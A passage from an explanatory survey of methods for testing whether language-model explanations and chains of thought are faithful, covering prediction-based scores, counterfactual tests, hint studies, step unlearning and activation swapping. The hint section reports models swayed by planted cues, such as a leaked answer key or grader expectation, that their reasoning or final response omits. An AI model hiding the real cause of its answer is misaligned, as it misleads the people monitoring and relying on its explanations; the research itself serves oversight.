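3. Five other language models predict how the first model will answer the new question. They see its original answer but not its explanation.
4. They predict again, this time with the explanation.
5. The first model answers the new question, which shows which predictions were right.

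If $a_0$ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and $a_1$ the accuracy with it, the score is

$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For example, a rise from 70% to 79% is 9 points out of a possible 30, or a score of 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. The benefit varied by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the new answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would take no active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers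 swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes be wrong. Mayne and colleagues estimated that such a predictor could score at most 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The models' explanations scored about 35%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

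These scores measure functional faithfulness because they depend only on the model's answers. To test whether the explanations also contained information available only to the model that gave the answer, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation of the same answer by a model from a different family. For GPT-5 models, their own explanations scored 35.9% and the substitutes scored 31.7%. For the other four model families, the models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the substitutes.

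Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage was consistent, but an outside model's explanations were nearly as useful for prediction, even though that model sees only the question and the answer and so cannot report the process. The advantage could also have another source. A model that has learned to associate chest pain strongly with heart disease may both base its diagnosis on chest pain and mention chest pain in its explanation, without the explanation drawing on the computation that produced the diagnosis.

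### Questions derived from the explanation

A deductive explanation also implies how the model should answer new questions, so researchers can test the explanation by asking them. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, developed such a test for a classifier that decides whether a picture entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the classifier judges that a picture entails "The dog is barking at the girl", and the explanation includes "The dog is an animal". The test replaces "dog" with "animal" in the statement. If its outputs fit the explanation, the classifier should judge that the picture also entails "The animal is barking at the girl".

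For contradictions, the expected label changes. If the statement is "The dog is barking" and the explanation is that the animal in the picture is a cat, not a dog, then replacing "dog" with "cat" should give a statement that the picture entails. The test's score is

$$1 - d(\hat{p}, p),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the classifier's distribution of probabilities over the three labels, $p$ is the expected one, and $d$ measures the distance between them.

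The rule for entailment treats the two phrases as interchangeable, which "The dog is an animal" does not justify. "No dog is barking" does not entail "No animal is barking", so the test could penalise a correct classifier. The rule for contradiction assumes that the explanation gives the only conflict. If the cat is also asleep, "The cat is barking" is still false, so an explanation that mentions only the animal's species fails the test even though it is true.

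Writing the new statements automatically also introduces errors. Sia and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-Neo, to extract the two phrases and substitute one for the other. They then asked people to judge altered statements written by hand, and checked whether the score was higher when the classifier agreed with those judgements. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the best version of the score reached between 0.63 and 0.75. The results were negative unless they left out cases where people's judgements didn't match the label that the explanation implied. The method therefore works best on explanations that are already good arguments.

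The test detected explanations written without access to the input. The average score was 0.126 when the program that wrote explanations received the picture, the statement and the label, but −0.245 when it received only the label. Another measure, based on how well explanations help a second model predict the label, rated the label-only explanations slightly higher. Sia and colleagues attribute this to leakage, since a sentence of the form "A is not B" reveals the label "contradiction" whatever A and B are.

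Some explanations include a claim about the effect of a specific change, which makes them simpler to test. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied reports written by language models about a separate classifier that predicts whether mild cognitive impairment will become Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Some reports included a claim that the result of a missing test, such as a brain scan, would or would not change the prediction. Using complete records for 307 patients, Kamalov hid a test result, collected the report, restored the result and ran the classifier again. Without verification, 27% to 41% of these claims were correct, which is worse than guessing. When a program checked each claim against the classifier and had the language model revise its report, accuracy rose to 69% for open-weight models and 99.9% for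 a proprietary one.

The same approach would work for the fact-checking verdict "not enough information". ProoFVer gave this verdict on the claim that Prague Castle "feeds" 1.8 million visitors a year because it found no evidence for that word. Adding a sentence to the evidence saying that the castle feeds them should change the verdict to "supported", while adding more sentences about the number of visitors should not.

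### Hints that go unmentioned

Experimenters can also add a reason for an answer that has nothing to do with the subject, and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought, with parameters anyone can download. The 498 multiple-choice questions covered general exams and graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted it as swayed by the hint and checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

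One of the six hints only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and Young left it out of the main analysis. The other five swayed 10,276 answers. The table gives the share of chains that acknowledged the hint, as judged by two methods. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale words, and a panel of three language models judged only the chains that had none.

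| Hint | Swayed answers | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (words, then panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
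| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By the stricter method, the models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), with no clear relation to model size. The choice of method matters most for the professor's opinion, because a chain of thought can mention it and then argue for the answer on other grounds. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the answer depends on the opinion may not.

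The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases in Young's test, compared with 39% in an earlier test by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025). Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judges used different criteria, and that the model itself may have changed. These percentages are therefore hard to treat as fixed properties of a model.

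Some of the chains that don't mention the hint may be correct to leave it out, because the hint may not have caused the change in answer. Young ran each question without a hint only once, and a model that is unsure between two answers may switch to the hinted one by chance.

People who see only the final response, without the chain of thought, learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which also uses hints and open-weight models, examined 10,506 cases where the hint swayed the model. It found the hint in both the chain and the response in 32.4% of cases, in the chain alone in 55.4%, in the response alone in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. A derivation in the final response can therefore consist entirely of scientific premises even when the chain of thought shows that the model also considered a leaked answer key. These figures come from a keyword search, so they count any mention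 of the hint, whether or not the model admitted that the hint decided its answer.

The hint test can show that an explanation leaves out a cause, because the researchers put the cause there themselves, but it cannot show that the steps in the explanation had no effect. A hint may lead a model to evaluate an answer that it would otherwise have ignored, and the model may then give that answer because of the argument it writes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues on similar grounds that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Researchers have to change the written steps to test whether they affect the answer.

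### Corrupting and unlearning steps

Suppose a fact-checker writes the following chain of thought before giving its verdict:

1. The Rodney King riots took place in Los Angeles County.
2. Los Angeles County is the most populous county in the USA.
3. The riots took place in the most populous county in the USA.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, describe four tests of such a chain that Lanham and colleagues proposed in 2023. Researchers can cut the chain off after the first step and ask for the answer, insert a mistake into the second step and let the model continue, replace the whole chain with dots, or paraphrase it. In the first three tests, an unchanged answer counts as a sign that the chain is unfaithful, because the model seems not to need it. In the paraphrase test, a changed answer counts as a sign of unfaithfulness, because only the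 wording of the chain is different.

The answer can stay the same for more than one reason. The model may have reached "supported" before it wrote anything, or it may have used the second step and corrected the inserted mistake. If the model has learned that Los Angeles County is the most populous, it can supply that step itself when the text is deleted. The derivation may then describe the inference correctly even though deleting the step doesn't change the answer.

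A changed answer shows that the text influenced the model, but not that the model followed the logical relation between the steps. A chain that breaks off mid-sentence is unusual input, and Zaman and Srivastava point out that this alone could disturb the answer. These tests also reveal little about a system such as ProoFVer, where changing an operator can change the verdict by design.

*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) proposes changing the model instead of the text. Researchers train the model to unlearn a single step, with a constraint that limits other changes to its behaviour. They then ask the original question again and have the model answer directly, without writing any reasoning. If $M$ is the original model and $M_i$ the model after it has unlearned step $i$, the chain passes when

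$$M_i(x) \neq M(x) \quad \text{for at least one } i.$$

A graded version measures how much probability moves away from the original answer, which indicates which steps matter most.

Unlearning a fact can show that the model relies on it even when deleting it from the chain of thought does not. If the model has stored the fact about Los Angeles County, deleting that sentence from the chain may leave the verdict unchanged, but unlearning the fact may change it. The unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, so it can't be used on problems that the model solves only by writing out the steps.

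The share of chains that pass is a lower bound on the share that are faithful. A faithful chain can fail because the model had another valid way to reach the answer, or because the unlearning did not remove the step's content. The bound assumes that a changed answer results from losing that step and not from other damage to the model.

Recent models also often solve hard problems without written reasoning, so a written chain may include only part of the computation, even if every step affects the answer.

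### Swapping internal states

The most direct test of process faithfulness looks inside the network for the intermediate results that an explanation describes. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduce their method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes $x + y$, stores the result at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. To test this:

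1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. The output is 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, and record the state at $L$.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the state at $L$ with the recorded one.

If $L$ stores $x + y$, the output should now be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In general, swapping in the state from the input $(x', y', z')$ should give

$$N^{L \leftarrow (x', y', z')}(x, y, z) = x' + y' + z$$

for every pair of inputs. A network that merely stored the sum at $L$ without using it would still output 6.

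Geiger and colleagues applied this method to classifiers that decide whether one artificial sentence entails another. A program had labelled the sentence pairs using MacCartney and Manning's natural logic. The program finds the relation between each pair of matching words, then combines these relations up a tree, first into relations between phrases and finally into the relation between the two sentences. The experiments tested whether a classifier trained on the labels computes the same intermediate relations.

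"Some baker sells some odd book" entails "Some baker sells some book" because every odd book is a book, which makes the relation between the objects forward entailment. Exchanging the objects gives a second pair, where the relation is reverse entailment and the label is "neutral". Suppose we run the classifier on the first pair but swap in the state from the second pair at the location that supposedly holds the relation between the objects. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from "entailment" to "neutral".

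BERT, a language model much smaller than current ones, reached 88.5% accuracy on this task after training, while an older type of network, a BiLSTM, reached 46.3%. For each node of the tree, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 sentence pairs the network had labelled correctly and tried all one million ordered combinations of them at each of many locations. They then looked for the largest set of sentence pairs within which every swap gave the output the tree predicts. They found sizeable sets in BERT for nearly every node, and much smaller ones in the BiLSTM. The relation between the objects, for example, matched best at BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective describing the first sentence's object.

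This is good evidence that a neural network can compute and use some of the steps in a natural logic derivation. But the match was partial, and a set could include as few as one swap that should change the output. For the other swaps, the correct result could be no change, which would also happen if the location played no role in the computation. Geiger and colleagues also tested the nodes one at a time, so the results do not show that BERT computes the whole tree on any single input.

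The training also made a match more likely, because BERT was trained on the correct relation for every pair of phrases within each sentence pair, as well as for the full pair. Without these extra examples, its accuracy fell to 54.5%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a classifier would learn the same steps from verdicts alone, which is how most fact-checking models are trained.

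Geiger and colleagues compared swapping with probing, a common method in which researchers train a small classifier to read a quantity from a network's states. The probes recovered the relation between the objects from almost every location tested, but swapping showed that the relation affected the output at only a few of them. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence of process faithfulness.

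The method could also test ProoFVer's operators. The proof for the claim about *The Trial* assigns alternation to "novel" and "short story". If this operator depends on those two phrases, then replacing the internal states for "novel" with states from evidence that says "short story" should change the operator to equivalence. If replacing the states for other parts of the evidence has the same effect, the operator depends on more than the two phrases shown in the proof.

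### Do faithfulness tests detect unfaithful explanations?

Tests of faithfulness are hard to check because nobody knows a model's true reasons in advance. Zaman and Srivastava created cases where the reasons should be known. They start with a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" and edit a language model in two ways, so that Rihanna is a researcher in one version and a lawyer in the other. Both versions should answer "no", but the explanation that she is a researcher is faithful only for the first.

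A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score. If $Z$ is a set of such pairs, with $e$ the faithful explanation and $e'$ the unfaithful one, the quality of a test $F$ is

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(e, e') \in Z} [F(e) > F(e')],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A test that assigns random scores would get about 0.5. The table shows the results on the fact-checking questions for two language models.

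| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Replace the chain with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Insert mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Paraphrase the chain | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| Compare which input words matter for the answer and for the chain | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| The same comparison, with the explanation after the answer | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| Check whether the explanation helps to predict the answer | 0.013 | 0.077 |
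| Insert a word and check whether the explanation mentions it | 0.000 | 0.000 |

No test beat chance on all four tasks with both models. The tasks also included analogies, counting objects and questions that need several facts. Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, beating chance significantly in five of eight comparisons. Replacing the chain with dots worked well on Qwen but favoured the unfaithful explanation on Gemma.

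Tests with only a few possible scores usually rate both explanations the same, and a tie counts as a failure. Their near-zero results therefore mean that they rarely distinguish between the two explanations, not that they rate the wrong one higher. When Zaman and Srivastava scored the cut-chain test as pass or fail, its result on Qwen dropped from 0.752 to 0.030.

The benchmark has weaknesses. In the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by putting the false facts in the prompt, so the faithful explanation largely repeated text already there. When they changed Qwen's parameters instead, cutting the chain short scored 0.484 on the fact-checking questions and replacing it with dots scored 0.459, so both advantages disappeared. The edits also did not always work. An edited model should be better at predicting the explanation that matches its edit than the other one. This was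 nearly always the case for the fact-checking questions but less than half the time for the analogies, so a poor result on the analogies may reflect a failed edit rather than a poor test.

These results suggest being cautious about any single faithfulness score, especially one for an individual explanation. The questions about Rihanna came without retrieved evidence, so they do not show whether the tests would work on a fact-checking system that takes its premises from documents.
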